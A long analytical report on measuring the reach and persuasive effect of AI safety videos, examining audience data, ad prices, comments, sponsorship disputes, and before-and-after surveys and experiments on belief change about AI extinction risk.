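Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT and took part in the first Frame Fellowship, reports a different audience. She told The Washington Post, in a story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that about 70% of her viewers are women and that her audience includes people in Britain, the United States, East Africa and the African diaspora. She thinks these viewers might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community.

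Oganah mainly discusses AI's effects on work, so her figures describe people an alignment video could reach through her, who may not have watched one. The fellowship asked its creators to devote 60% of their videos during the eight weeks to AI's effects on society, which include automation as well as catastrophe. Splitting her audience figures by topic would show whether the same women watch videos about both.

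Computerphile's viewers are probably much more technical. Abramovitch described them as largely young people interested in science and engineering who like to think about academic problems in their spare time, and he believed that much of Miles's audience came from Computerphile. His description is plausible for a channel about computer science, but it is his impression rather than data from the channel. This matters because he gave Miles's viewers far more weight than anyone else's when he compared the channels.

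80,000 Hours has published the most about watch time but almost nothing about who its viewers are. Messinger said in the retrospective that the team lacks good data on this. The team had deliberately postponed the question. In September 2025 she wrote that it was still finding out whether it could make good videos and would think about reaching particular people later. The March 2026 *Half-year update* gave a new view count for the second video but no information about its viewers.

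A demographic breakdown would only partly fill the gap. The video program's aims include getting people to change careers, so the team would need to know how many viewers are students, engineers or civil servants, and how many had already heard of AI risk. YouTube's estimates of age, gender and country don't include this information. A survey linked from the videos could collect it, but the most enthusiastic viewers would be the most likely to respond.

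The same person may also behave differently on different platforms. YouTube's share of the time people spent on the 80,000 Hours podcast rose from 20% in 2024 to 64% in June 2025, after the podcast began releasing video interviews. 80,000 Hours cautioned that this growth might be less exciting than it looked, because its YouTube audience could be less engaged than listeners elsewhere.

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, a follow-up to Abramovitch and Chen's post, Trazzi (2025) wrote that people who watch AI safety videos on YouTube tend to subscribe to all the AI safety channels. He based this on conversations, and viewers who discuss these channels with a creator are likely to be unusually devoted. His claim may hold for the regular audience of long interviews but not for the millions who saw an AI in Context video because YouTube recommended it.

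For some videos, reaching a few particular viewers matters more than average watch time. Trazzi's documentary about a hunger strike against Google DeepMind had 87,000 views and 2,600 watch hours, or less than two minutes per view. Trazzi still considered it a success, partly because friends at DeepMind wrote to him about it, which he took to mean that staff had watched it. These messages are weak evidence of how widely the video circulated inside the company, but YouTube's dashboard would not have shown that either.

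### What advertisers pay

Without better data, creators have used advertising prices to guess who is watching. Advertisers usually pay more to reach people with money to spend, so a high CPM (the price of a thousand ad impressions) may indicate a richer or more specialised audience.

Trazzi reported an average playback-based CPM of $14.80 for his YouTube channel. He compared it with figures on a website and concluded that it was higher than that of 97.5% of channels in Britain and close to that level in the United States. He said he used the first website he found and that others would probably give different results.

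Spartz gave a typical range of $3 to $10 per thousand views for long YouTube videos, and his own figures were $4 and $7. Trazzi's figure is two or three times as high, but it is the price per thousand plays that carried ads, while Spartz's figures are his earnings per thousand views of any kind. The difference therefore doesn't show that Trazzi's viewers are worth more to advertisers. If half of Trazzi's plays had ads and he kept half of the money, he would have earned $3.70 per thousand views, less than Spartz did.

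Sponsorships may reveal more about a channel's audience than ordinary ads do, because sponsors choose the channel, while YouTube places many ads according to the individual viewer. Spartz estimated that a sponsor pays five to ten times the ordinary ad rate, or $30,000 to $70,000 for a long video with a million views. Abramovitch gave the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that he said pays millions to appear on channels such as Stand-up Maths and the Dwarkesh Patel podcast. Neither has an especially large audience, but the firm wants to hire people who are good at mathematics and evidently believes these channels reach them.

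Spartz applied the same reasoning to short clips. He estimated that a view of a short clip is worth between a tenth and a hundredth as much to advertisers as a view of a long video, and thought a sponsor might sell more through a long video with a million views than through a short one with 100 million. He attributed this to makers of short videos having little influence over their viewers. But a view of a short clip also lasts a fraction of the time, which would explain some of the gap even if the viewers were the same people.

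Jane Street's needs overlap with those of a donor who wants more people working on AI safety, but the price an advertiser pays doesn't show whether a viewer understands the argument or could act on it.

80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships, and the results generally met or exceeded its expectations. In 2025 it looked more closely at the people those ads had brought in, and found that the ads were attracting promising users less cost-effectively than it wanted. It then cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

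## Comments, likes and public criticism

Watch time shows how long people stayed with a video, but not what they thought of it. Some viewers share their opinions publicly by clicking "like", writing a comment or making a video in reply. These reactions can reveal what confuses or annoys people, but they are poor evidence that a video changed minds.

### Likes and dislikes

By December 2025, AI in Context's first video had 363,413 likes and about 35,000 comments, according to 80,000 Hours. Its second had 156,203 likes and 14,500 comments. That is about 0.4 comments per 100 views for the first video and 0.5 for the second.

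Messinger was surprised that the comment rates were so low, because the first video had seemed to attract a huge number of comments. The total was large enough that reading them all, at ten seconds each, would take about 97 hours. She got a typical range of 0.5% to 2% from the chatbot Claude, but Claude was also the source of the watch-time benchmarks she distrusted, so this range is weak evidence too.

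Likes made up 97.3% of the first video's ratings, which implies about 10,000 dislikes. YouTube has hidden dislike counts from the public since 2021, so outsiders can't check this figure or compare it with other channels. 80,000 Hours gave no equivalent figure for the second video. Likes and dislikes came to only 4.2% of the first video's views, and people who thought it was nonsense may have left without rating it.

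Likes are also ambiguous, because a viewer may have found the argument convincing, already agreed with it, enjoyed the host, or wanted to help the channel. When the third video came out, 80,000 Hours asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to like it or leave a comment, "even a short one", to help with YouTube's algorithm. A few hundred supporters make little difference to a total of 363,413, but they could easily distort the ratio for a small channel.

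### What viewers wrote

80,000 Hours sorted the comments on its first two videos into things people liked and things they didn't. Viewers praised the research, the production and Aric Floyd's presenting. One wrote that his "gentle, well informed voice broke my heart".

Critics of the first video disliked its framing of AI as a contest between the United States and China, and called it speculative and alarmist. Others thought it too credulous about AI, arguing that language models are just "prediction tools" that can't become superintelligent. This last complaint is the most informative about persuasion because it shows that a viewer rejected a premise of the argument, whereas a viewer who praises the lighting may or may not accept the argument.

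The second video also drew complaints of alarmism. Some viewers thought it was too hard on Elon Musk and called it "woke", while others thought it was too soft on him, and one wondered whether that was for legal reasons. Messinger felt that the comments were balanced between the two and that few people were angry. That is reassuring for a video on a political subject, but the team published no counts, and almost any video about Musk, even a biased one, would get some complaints from each side.

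Some viewers of the first video also guessed that Floyd, or the whole video, was AI-generated. The team explained this by saying they were "too perfect". Such suspicions can be more damaging when they are partly right. In August 2026, some of Hank Green's viewers suspected that AI had written part of a video because it included the words "I appreciate the pushback". According to Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos*, Green said AI had not written the line, but he apologised and was concerned by how heavily he had come to rely on AI earlier in the process.

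Some viewers reported dread. One, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, felt after the first video that there was nothing they could do, and worried that college students due to graduate after 2027 would feel worse. The commenter wanted later videos to include practical steps, and 80,000 Hours tried to make the next steps clearer in its third video. Another had avoided *AI 2027* to protect their mental health, but Floyd's manner helped them get through it. Two comments on a forum where most readers already know the subject can't show how common either reaction was.

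Comments are most useful when they point to a particular problem. One forum reader couldn't tell how Sable, the fictional AI in the third video, had stopped its competitors, or why it behaved as it did in the section on extinction. Another thought the video might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it on one. A scriptwriter can act on the first comment even if very few viewers were confused. Checking the second requires testing the video on a general audience, because the forum's readers are not one.

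### Research on comments

There appears to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 that systematically codes comments on AI alignment videos. The closest studies cover other subjects or count comments without analyzing their content.

*Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) compared keywords in AI videos with the videos' views, likes and comments. Controversial and ethical topics, such as AI art and unregulated technology, attracted many comments. But a high comment count could mean that viewers agreed, objected, or argued with each other.

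Abdullah's master's thesis, *AI And Job Futures*, used language models to identify the sentiment and themes of 11,708 YouTube comments on AI and jobs. Over half were negative. Sentiment analysis would be misleading for alignment videos, because a negative comment such as "this terrified me" probably comes from a viewer who accepted the argument, while a positive one such as "great science fiction, loved it" comes from a viewer who did not.

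The analysis closest to this subject covers newspaper comments. LessWrong user gabrielrecc had the AI model Claude Fable sort New York Times readers' comments, first on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face and later on a guest essay by Nate Soares. Claude assigned each comment with at least two upvotes to one theme and ranked the themes by total upvotes. "Existential alarm" ranked first in the comments on the incident. gabrielrecc concluded that existential risk is now an acceptable topic, at least among the paper's left-leaning readers.

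That is a reasonable reading of what those readers were willing to endorse in public. But people who had just read about an AI incident may have been unusually alarmed, and early comments have more time to collect upvotes. The one-theme rule also loses information, for example when a comment praises an essay but doubts its conclusion.

A sound study of alignment videos would choose them by a fixed rule, so that it included unpopular videos as well as popular ones. Researchers would collect the comments soon after release and again some weeks later, to see which had disappeared. They would then analyze a random sample instead of the comments at the top. About 400 comments would be enough to estimate the share that raise a given theme to within five percentage points.

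The coding scheme would need separate categories for praise of the production, agreement with the argument, a claimed change of mind, fear, and distrust of the makers. A comment could belong to several categories. At least two people would code the same comments independently and report how often they agreed. A language model could classify the rest if its labels matched the human coders' labels on comments not used to develop the classifier. Reporting results by author as well as by comment would keep a few prolific commenters from dominating the results.

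### Why comments are poor evidence of persuasion

Even a perfect study of comments would describe only the people who comment rather than the whole audience. At most 35,000 people commented on the first AI in Context video, and fewer if some commented more than once.

People who comment on a video probably feel more strongly about it than those who don't. Suppose a video has a million viewers, of whom 100,000 love it, 50,000 hate it and 850,000 are lukewarm. If 2% of the people with strong feelings comment and 0.1% of the others do, the video gets 3,850 comments, a rate close to that of AI in Context's first video. Lukewarm viewers make up 85% of the audience but write only 22% of the comments, so the comment section would make the audience seem more passionate and divided than it is.

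Comments from a community that shares a video's aims are poor evidence of whether the video would persuade a sceptic. One forum user wrote that they were commenting on an AI risk video "for the sake of evenness", because everyone before them had been positive. They thought the video was misleading because it attributed a "70% chance of extinction" to two chatbots, apparently after prompts chosen to get frightening answers.

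YouTube also ranks comments, so most viewers see only a few of them. A channel's owner can remove comments or hold them for review, and an outsider can't tell from the page what is missing. There is no evidence that AI in Context removed criticism, and its own list of complaints suggests that plenty of it stayed up.

The makers choose which comments to quote. The AI in Context retrospective used the same compliment, about the lighting in a shot of the Earth, as praise for both videos. This may be a harmless slip in a post that language models helped to draft, but it shows that a few selected quotations are weak evidence.

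A comment such as "this changed my mind" is better evidence of persuasion than a like because it describes a change in belief, but it doesn't show what the person believed before or whether the change lasted. Researchers can ask about both in a survey, and can include viewers who would never have commented.

### The dispute over paid messages

Much of the public criticism concerns who pays for the videos. On 5 September 2026, Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a large YouTube following, released a video about being offered money to warn that AI would kill everyone. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI", 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that she refused the offer, which came from a lobbying firm that would not name its funder. The firm had already written the script and decided which papers she should cite and how frightened she should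 look.

Hossenfelder also said that people pay for optimistic messages about AI, and that most such deals go undisclosed. Her own case is one offer from an unnamed funder, so it can't show how common such deals are. But there is other evidence of payments on the opposing side. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, quoted a WIRED report that marketing agencies had offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to promote the views of Build American AI, a group that campaigns against AI regulation. One sample line began "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US", which would present a paid message as the creator's personal discovery.

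In *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (2026), the physics blogger 4 gravitons defended funding creators and compared grants for videos on AI risk to the foundation money behind children's educational television. The blogger saw some YouTubers as teachers, who often accept grants to cover a subject, and others as closer to journalists, whose audiences want an independent judgment. Hossenfelder belongs to the second group, so the blogger thought that approaching her was a mistake but that the same pitch would have been reasonable for many others.

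The distinction is useful, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The blogger wrote that bias is rarely a worry in children's television because the topics aren't new, whereas experts disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's survival. A grant that leaves the content to the creator is also very different from a finished script with stage directions. The blogger assumed that the offer came from effective altruists, a group of philanthropists many of whom worry about AI. That may be right, but it is a guess if the firm never named its funder.

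ControlAI's sponsorship of SciShow had caused a similar argument earlier. A response video, *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*, criticized the episode for comparing AI development with the Manhattan Project and accused the sponsor of spreading industry propaganda that distracts people from problems such as disinformation. Another video, *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, by a software professional, extended the criticism to the science channels Kurzgesagt and Kyle Hill.

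In a statement that The Philadelphia Inquirer published months before Hossenfelder's video, Green said he wanted to expose viewers to a variety of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel, including some with critics of AI companies' hype. This is a fair answer to the accusation that he promotes a single view, but people who watched only the SciShow episode would not have seen those interviews.

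The claim that AI companies are behind the warnings became more common after Jacob Coxon's viral post that September. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answered that researchers with no ties to the companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. The survey is good evidence that the companies did not invent the concern, but it is irrelevant to whether a particular sponsored video is balanced.

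In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets attacking AI safety advocates and traced much of the activity to accounts linked to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. He acknowledged that AI safety groups are well funded too, and that some of the busiest critics had no known industry ties. He found the tweets by searching for particular lines of attack, so his sample can't show what share of all sceptics have such ties. The surge after Coxon's post might have been coordinated, or many people might have been reacting to the same news.

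### Whether funding changes viewers' trust

None of these writers measured whether viewers trust creators less after learning who sponsored them. The response videos show that some people objected to SciShow's sponsor, but not how many did or whether they had trusted SciShow on AI before.

Comments show how the accusation spreads. Under a post by the newsletter Under the Desk News, one reader called Soares and others who warn about AI "doomsayers and shills" with links to big technology companies. Another replied to check they had understood, restating the claim that Soares's campaign was a front for shutting down open-source AI. The second reader may have been learning about AI risk and the supposed plot at the same time.

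SciShow could look for an effect in its own data by checking whether regular viewers who watched the sponsored episode came back less often than those who watched other episodes. The result would be hard to interpret because the topic, as well as the sponsor, might have put people off. Any later fall in Green's audience could also be due to the row over his use of AI.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could show the same video to randomly chosen groups, telling one about the funding at the start, another only afterwards, and a third not at all, then ask each group whether it trusted the presenter and accepted the argument. The timing matters because the Future of Life Institute requires its creators to disclose its support, while Hossenfelder's complaint is largely about deals that viewers never hear of. Viewers may not mind much if they are told at the start, but may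 feel cheated if they find out from a critic.

Viewers' trust in the presenter and their acceptance of the argument could also change independently. A creator needs the audience's trust for every later video, while a sponsor may need it for only one. Hossenfelder's supporters pay her for her independent judgment, so losing their trust could cost her more than the sponsorship fee.

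## Before-and-after tests of belief change

The most direct way to find out whether a video changed people's minds is to ask them the same questions before and after they watch it. Several groups have run such tests with material about AI risk, and most found that people were more worried afterwards. But most participants read an article or attended a live event rather than watched a video, and no test included a group that saw nothing about AI.

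### The Existential Risk Observatory's first round

The Existential Risk Observatory ran the earliest of these tests in December 2022. Alexia Georgiadis reported the results in a paper, and Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, described them in *Paper Summary* (2023).

The Observatory ran ten surveys, each testing one item on 50 American or Dutch adults. It recruited them through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Participants answered some questions, read or watched the item, and then answered the questions again.

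Three of the ten items were videos: a CNN report about Stephen Hawking's fear of AI, a video of warnings by Elon Musk, and one by PewDiePie, among the best-known creators on YouTube. The other seven were articles from Vox, Salon, CNBC, The Washington Post and the Dutch newspapers AD and Trouw. So only 150 of the 500 participants watched a video, and none came from a channel that specialises in AI alignment.

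One question asked participants to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. The Observatory defined the conversion rate as the share of participants who, after seeing the item, added AI to their list or moved it higher. Another question asked for the probability, as a percentage, that AI would cause human extinction in the next century.

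Conversion rates ranged from 26% to 64% and averaged 40%. The average estimated probability of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

Some of the spread between items is probably due to chance. If every item had a true conversion rate of 40%, samples of 50 people would still typically produce a gap of about 20 points between the highest and lowest results. The actual gap was 38 points, so some items probably worked better than others, but the extremes would probably be closer together if the study were repeated.

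The CNN video seems to have done best. It converted far more people than a different CNN video that the Observatory tested a few months later, which converted 48%, so it may well be the item that reached 64%. Under Barten's post, Geoffrey Miller suggested that the reason was Hawking's reputation as a genius who was not politically divisive. Jakub Kraus pointed out that most of the video is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, and that an article mainly about Hawking had unremarkable results. He thought Barrat's smooth delivery might explain the difference, but one video isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

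Videos raised awareness more than articles, by 4.8 points on average (p < 0.01). If that difference was measured on the probability question, estimates rose by about 10 points after a video and 5 after an article. But three of the seven articles were in Dutch and all the videos were in English, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between countries. The videos also featured much more famous people than most of the articles. Three videos are too few to show that video as a format is more persuasive.

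Women moved 4.3 points more than men, and people with a bachelor's degree moved 3 points more than people with other levels of education. The Observatory also compared groups by age, country and field of work. Comparing more groups makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance, and the education result (p < 0.05) is less certain than the gender result (p < 0.01).

A reader, Vasco Grilo, objected to how the Observatory counted changes on the probability question. It counted any rise as a success, whether one point or fifty, and any fall as no effect. A video that frightened half its viewers and reassured the other half would therefore look like a success. Barten replied that the full paper also covered average changes, which take falls into account.

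Another commenter on *Paper Summary* didn't want their own project's success measured by how many people had "a new nightmare to stress them out". Barten answered that people have a right to know about the risk and can generally handle the emotions. A related limit of the measure is that it counts a rise from 60% to 90% as a success, just as it does a rise from 0% to 5%, regardless of which estimate is more reasonable.

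### The missing follow-up

The Existential Risk Observatory didn't contact participants again, so it has no evidence of its own on how long the changes lasted. It says this in its summary, but adds that in previous research about half of such effects tended to persist.

Barten later used the figure without the caveat. In an appeal for funding, he put the conversion rate for the Observatory's own articles at 34% to 50%, "of which about half remains over time". He has also given an average "persistent conversion rate" of 22%, which appears to be half of a measured rate. From this he estimated that the Observatory had converted about 1.8 million people, though he acknowledged that his readership estimates might be too high. He used the same readership estimates to calculate minutes of attention per dollar.

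### The second round

In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more news items, again with 50 people each, all in the United States. It kept the two earlier questions and added one about how concerned participants were, on a scale from 0 to 10. The rises in the table are the changes in the average answer that the Observatory reported.

| Item | Conversion rate | Rise in estimated probability | Rise in concern |
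|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI "going rogue" | 52% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN video with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC item with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time article by Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | – | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | About 30% | About 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 |

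The measures sometimes rank videos differently. The Fox News video raised the average probability estimate about as much as The Economist's did, but it had one of the lowest conversion rates and the smallest effect on concern. The median estimate barely moved, so a few participants who gave much higher numbers may have caused most of the rise in the average.

The two Fox News items also don't clearly show whether video works better than text. The video did better on probability, and the article did slightly better on concern. They covered different stories, too. The video was about the White House's response to worries about AI, while the article quoted an AI pioneer who thought AI could wipe out humanity.

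The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the commenter Peter Wildeford noted that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. In a more conservative sample, Fox News might have ranked first.

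Longer articles tended to have higher conversion rates. The relationship was weaker for videos, and the first CNN video didn't fit it. Length and content varied together, so a creator can't conclude that adding ten minutes to a video would make it more persuasive.

In the same surveys, support for a six-month pause in training AI systems more advanced than GPT-4 rose from 24% to 39%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*. Support for a government ban if the companies didn't pause rose from 22% to 35%. People also said they were more likely to vote in a referendum on the subject.

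Support for a pause was highest after the CNN and CNBC items, at 54% for each. Both had titles saying that AI needed to be paused, so some participants may have been repeating what they had just heard. Support fell after a Fox News item. This pattern could mean that the particular argument in each item persuaded participants, or that they worked out which answer the researchers wanted.

When Wildeford asked whether the sample was large enough, Barten replied that a small sample is plenty for detecting a big change, such as a rise from 5% to 50%. Barten is right about random error, but a larger sample wouldn't help if participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

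### A live event at Harvard

The most detailed later test took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026, at a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the subject of AI in Context's third video. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, led the discussion.

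Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The event was much longer and more balanced than most videos. It was recorded for YouTube, but the survey covers only people in the room.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could continue largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but only because the middle participant moved up by one range. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one, and 6 gave a lower one.

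People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The trend across the other groups is more convincing, partly because they all started with similar estimates, so newcomers had little extra room to rise.

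Self-reported familiarity could still be misleading. Kestin and Soares asked about it only after the event, when people who had just heard many unfamiliar arguments might have been more inclined to say they had known only a little. Newcomers also had less reason to be sure of their first answer, and may have been more willing to go along with the speaker.

The audience wasn't typical of the public either. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. After the talk, 96% agreed. Forty people answered only the first survey. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early, the average change would look larger than it was.

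### Short texts and interactive videos

In a pilot study, Noah Wilson tested four short texts about AI risk and no videos. Wilson recruited 20 friends and relatives and 80 people from Prolific, and each person read one text, which took about three minutes. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned, including 21% who said much more concerned. About 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

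Wilson asked people only once, at the end, how the text had affected them, so this wasn't strictly a before-and-after test. People had to remember what they thought three minutes earlier and judge what had caused any change. The question also suggests that the text should have had an effect, and someone already worried about AI might choose "more concerned" just to express agreement.

Wilson assigned the texts at random, which is a good way to compare them. A story about people gradually losing control of AI scored highest, and an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally scored lowest, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. He also reported an effect size of 0.228 for concern, which measures how much the four texts differed from one another. He took it to mean that reading the material had a moderate impact, but the figure would be close to zero if all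 four texts had raised everyone's concern by the same amount, so it doesn't measure how much reading any of them changed people's minds.

Wilson paid $125.71 for his 80 Prolific participants, so a comparison group of 80 people who read about something else would have cost only about $125 more.

The workshops run by Martin Percy, the commenter who proposed building questions into alignment videos, are closer to the subject because they use video. In *AI Basics: Thrills or Chills?*, participants say at the start and end how important they think the AI revolution is:

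| Answer | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| As important as the internet | About 20% | About 0% |
| As important as the Industrial Revolution | About 70% | About 60% |
| As important as the evolution of humans | About 10% | About 40% |

At least 30% of participants must have changed their answer for the last row to grow this much. Percy, who has run the workshop at Cornell, Cambridge and the UK Cabinet Office, considers the result a clear change in belief. However, he acknowledges that he made the workshops himself, and he gave average percentages without the number of participants.

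The question also measures perceived importance rather than danger, so a person could change their answer from "internet" to "evolution of humans" because they now expect AI to cure every disease. People who stop to answer questions and take part in a workshop also give a kind of attention that an ordinary YouTube video rarely gets, so the result can't be credited to video alone.

### How a video could seem to work

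A before-and-after test can show a large shift even if a video changed few minds. In a made-up example, 100 people estimate the probability of extinction from AI before and after watching a video.

| What happens | People | Effect on the group's average | People whose estimate rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| They guess, and their second guess differs from the first by 10 points, up for half of them and down for the other half | 40 | 0 | 20 |
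| They give an answer 20 points higher because they think the study wants it | 15 | +3 points | 15 |
| They think harder the second time and raise their estimate by 10 points | 10 | +1 point | 10 |
| The video persuades them, and they raise their estimate by 20 points | 10 | +2 points | 10 |
| They give the same answer both times | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | +6 points | 55 |

The average rises by 6 points, close to the 6.8 the Observatory found, and 55% of participants give a higher number the second time. But the video persuades only 10% of participants and accounts for 2 of the 6 points.

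Respondents may well guess when asked for a probability. In the discussion of *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a later survey by the Observatory, Barten wrote that many people "would just give a number", sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an existential risk at all. Random guesses inflate any measure that counts only rises in people's estimates, but they don't change the group's average because the rises and falls cancel out.

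They can also produce regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high answers to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose the 40 guessers all hover around 15%, with half saying 10% the first time and 20% the second, and the other half doing the reverse. A researcher who looked only at the people who started at 10% would conclude that the video had doubled sceptics' estimates. This is a particular risk when a creator advertises that a video works best on people who were unconvinced.

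The 15 people who give the answer they think the researchers want show a demand effect. Participants can easily guess the purpose of these studies, because they answer a question about extinction, watch a video about AI causing extinction, and then see the same question again. The Observatory's list of three threats may be especially easy to influence, because AI is fresh in participants' minds. But random guessing affects it less, since people have to think of AI for themselves.

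Demand effects can explain only some of the conversions, though. About 93% of the Americans in the first round didn't mention AI beforehand, and on average 60% of participants weren't converted even after reading or watching something about AI. If most people were trying to please the researchers, the conversion rates should have been much higher.

Adding a comparison group would remove some of these problems. Suppose another 100 people watched a video about gardening and answered the same questions twice. This group would also include the guessers and the people who think harder, so its average would rise by 1 point and 30 people would give a higher estimate. Subtracting these figures leaves 5 points and 25 people. Those results are still too high, because people who watched the gardening video would have no reason to think the researchers wanted them to worry about AI.

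Prolific participants are paid to finish the survey, while YouTube viewers can leave whenever they like, so a test on Prolific may overstate a video's effect on YouTube. If only 15% of YouTube viewers reach the main argument, a video that persuades 10 of every 100 paid participants might persuade only 1.5 of every 100 viewers. The real figure could be higher or lower, because people who choose to click on a video about AI differ from people who are paid to watch one.

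Multiplying a conversion rate by a view count would therefore be a mistake. For example, applying the Observatory's average of 40% to the 8.9 million views of AI in Context's first video would give 3.6 million converts, but most people watched only part of that video, and the Observatory never tested it.

### What a follow-up can repair

Asking people again a week or a month later shows whether a change lasted. It should also reduce demand effects, since people feel less pressure to agree with a video they saw some time ago.

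The best evidence on persistence comes from studies of written arguments and survey questions on other political subjects. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, analyzed 18 experiments and found that effects were about half as large after 10 days. The effects of new information lasted longer than those of wording that only drew attention to something people already knew. An alignment video can both inform viewers and draw their attention to AI. Its explanation of why an AI system might resist being switched off may stay with them, while their increased attention to AI will probably fade.

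In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) gave more than 3,500 people either one of five opinion articles or nothing, and surveyed them immediately, after 10 days and after 30 days. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), the difference in opinion between readers and non-readers shrank by about half in the first 10 days and then changed little. A good argument about AI could plausibly have a lasting effect too, though the study did not test videos.

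The Observatory's "half remains" figure may come from research like this, but both studies measured the difference between people who saw a message and people who didn't, which isn't the same as a before-and-after change. In the example above, halving the 6-point rise gives a lasting effect of 3 points, which is more than the 2 points the video originally caused. If half of the video's effect lasted, 1 point would remain.

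A follow-up also can't separate a video's effect from the effects of other events in the meantime. The Existential Risk Observatory has put its list question to new groups of about 300 Americans since 2022. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026. Barten calls this a rough measure, but if it is approximately right, the share naming AI in a group that watched a video in December 2025 could have risen by 10 percentage points by a follow-up later in 2026, even if the video had no effect.

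Dropout can also bias the results. In the opinion article study, 84% of participants answered the follow-up after 10 days and 69% after 30. The researchers could check that readers and non-readers were about equally likely to drop out. Without a comparison group, this check isn't possible, and a follow-up may mostly reach the people who liked the video.

The same study included a second experiment as a distraction, in case people were remembering their earlier answers or guessing what the researchers wanted. In his broader analysis, Coppock reported that such precautions made a negligible difference, so demand effects may be smaller in practice than in the invented example. Researchers would still have to test this for AI videos, whose message is more alarming and easier to guess.

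### What the tests still support

The Observatory's studies are fairly good evidence that a short article or video can introduce people to the idea that AI might cause human extinction. Few participants mentioned AI beforehand, but many did minutes later, without being given it as an option. This is a modest success, because people can name AI without understanding the argument, but it is close to what a creator wants from an introductory video.

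The Harvard survey is some evidence that persuasion works best on newcomers. If the same is true of videos, a million views from people who have never heard of AI alignment would change more minds than a million from people who already follow several channels on it. Creators could check this by asking viewers how familiar they are with AI alignment before they watch the video instead of afterwards.

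The 40% conversion rate is best treated as a generous estimate of the share of people a news item would convert if they paid attention to all of it. None of the tests covered long explainers like AI in Context's, which have more time to build an argument.

Comparisons between items are more useful than the size of any single shift, because guessing and demand effects are likely to affect similar items in similar ways. For example, a creator could show two cuts of a video to 50 people each and see which cut changes more people's minds. With groups that small, the rates would need to differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. The test could reveal a cut that failed badly, but it would be too small to show which of two good cuts was better.

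## Controlled experiments and message tests

A controlled experiment includes the comparison group that the before-and-after tests lacked. Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment on an AI alignment video in 2025 or 2026. The available evidence comes from tests of written messages about AI risk and from experiments with videos on other subjects.

The closest match is an experiment with videos about technology and jobs. In June 2026, Bottan and Preuss (2026) of Cornell University registered *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a plan to show each of 1,500 people one of three educational videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the control video covers the Coase theorem, an economic idea about bargaining. Participants then answer questions on the economy and AI regulation, and can opt in to training.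 The registry lists no results yet. The results would show whether a short explainer can change views on AI policy, but neither technology video deals with losing control of AI.

### Headlines about existential risk

The best evidence on existential risk messages comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone similar across groups.

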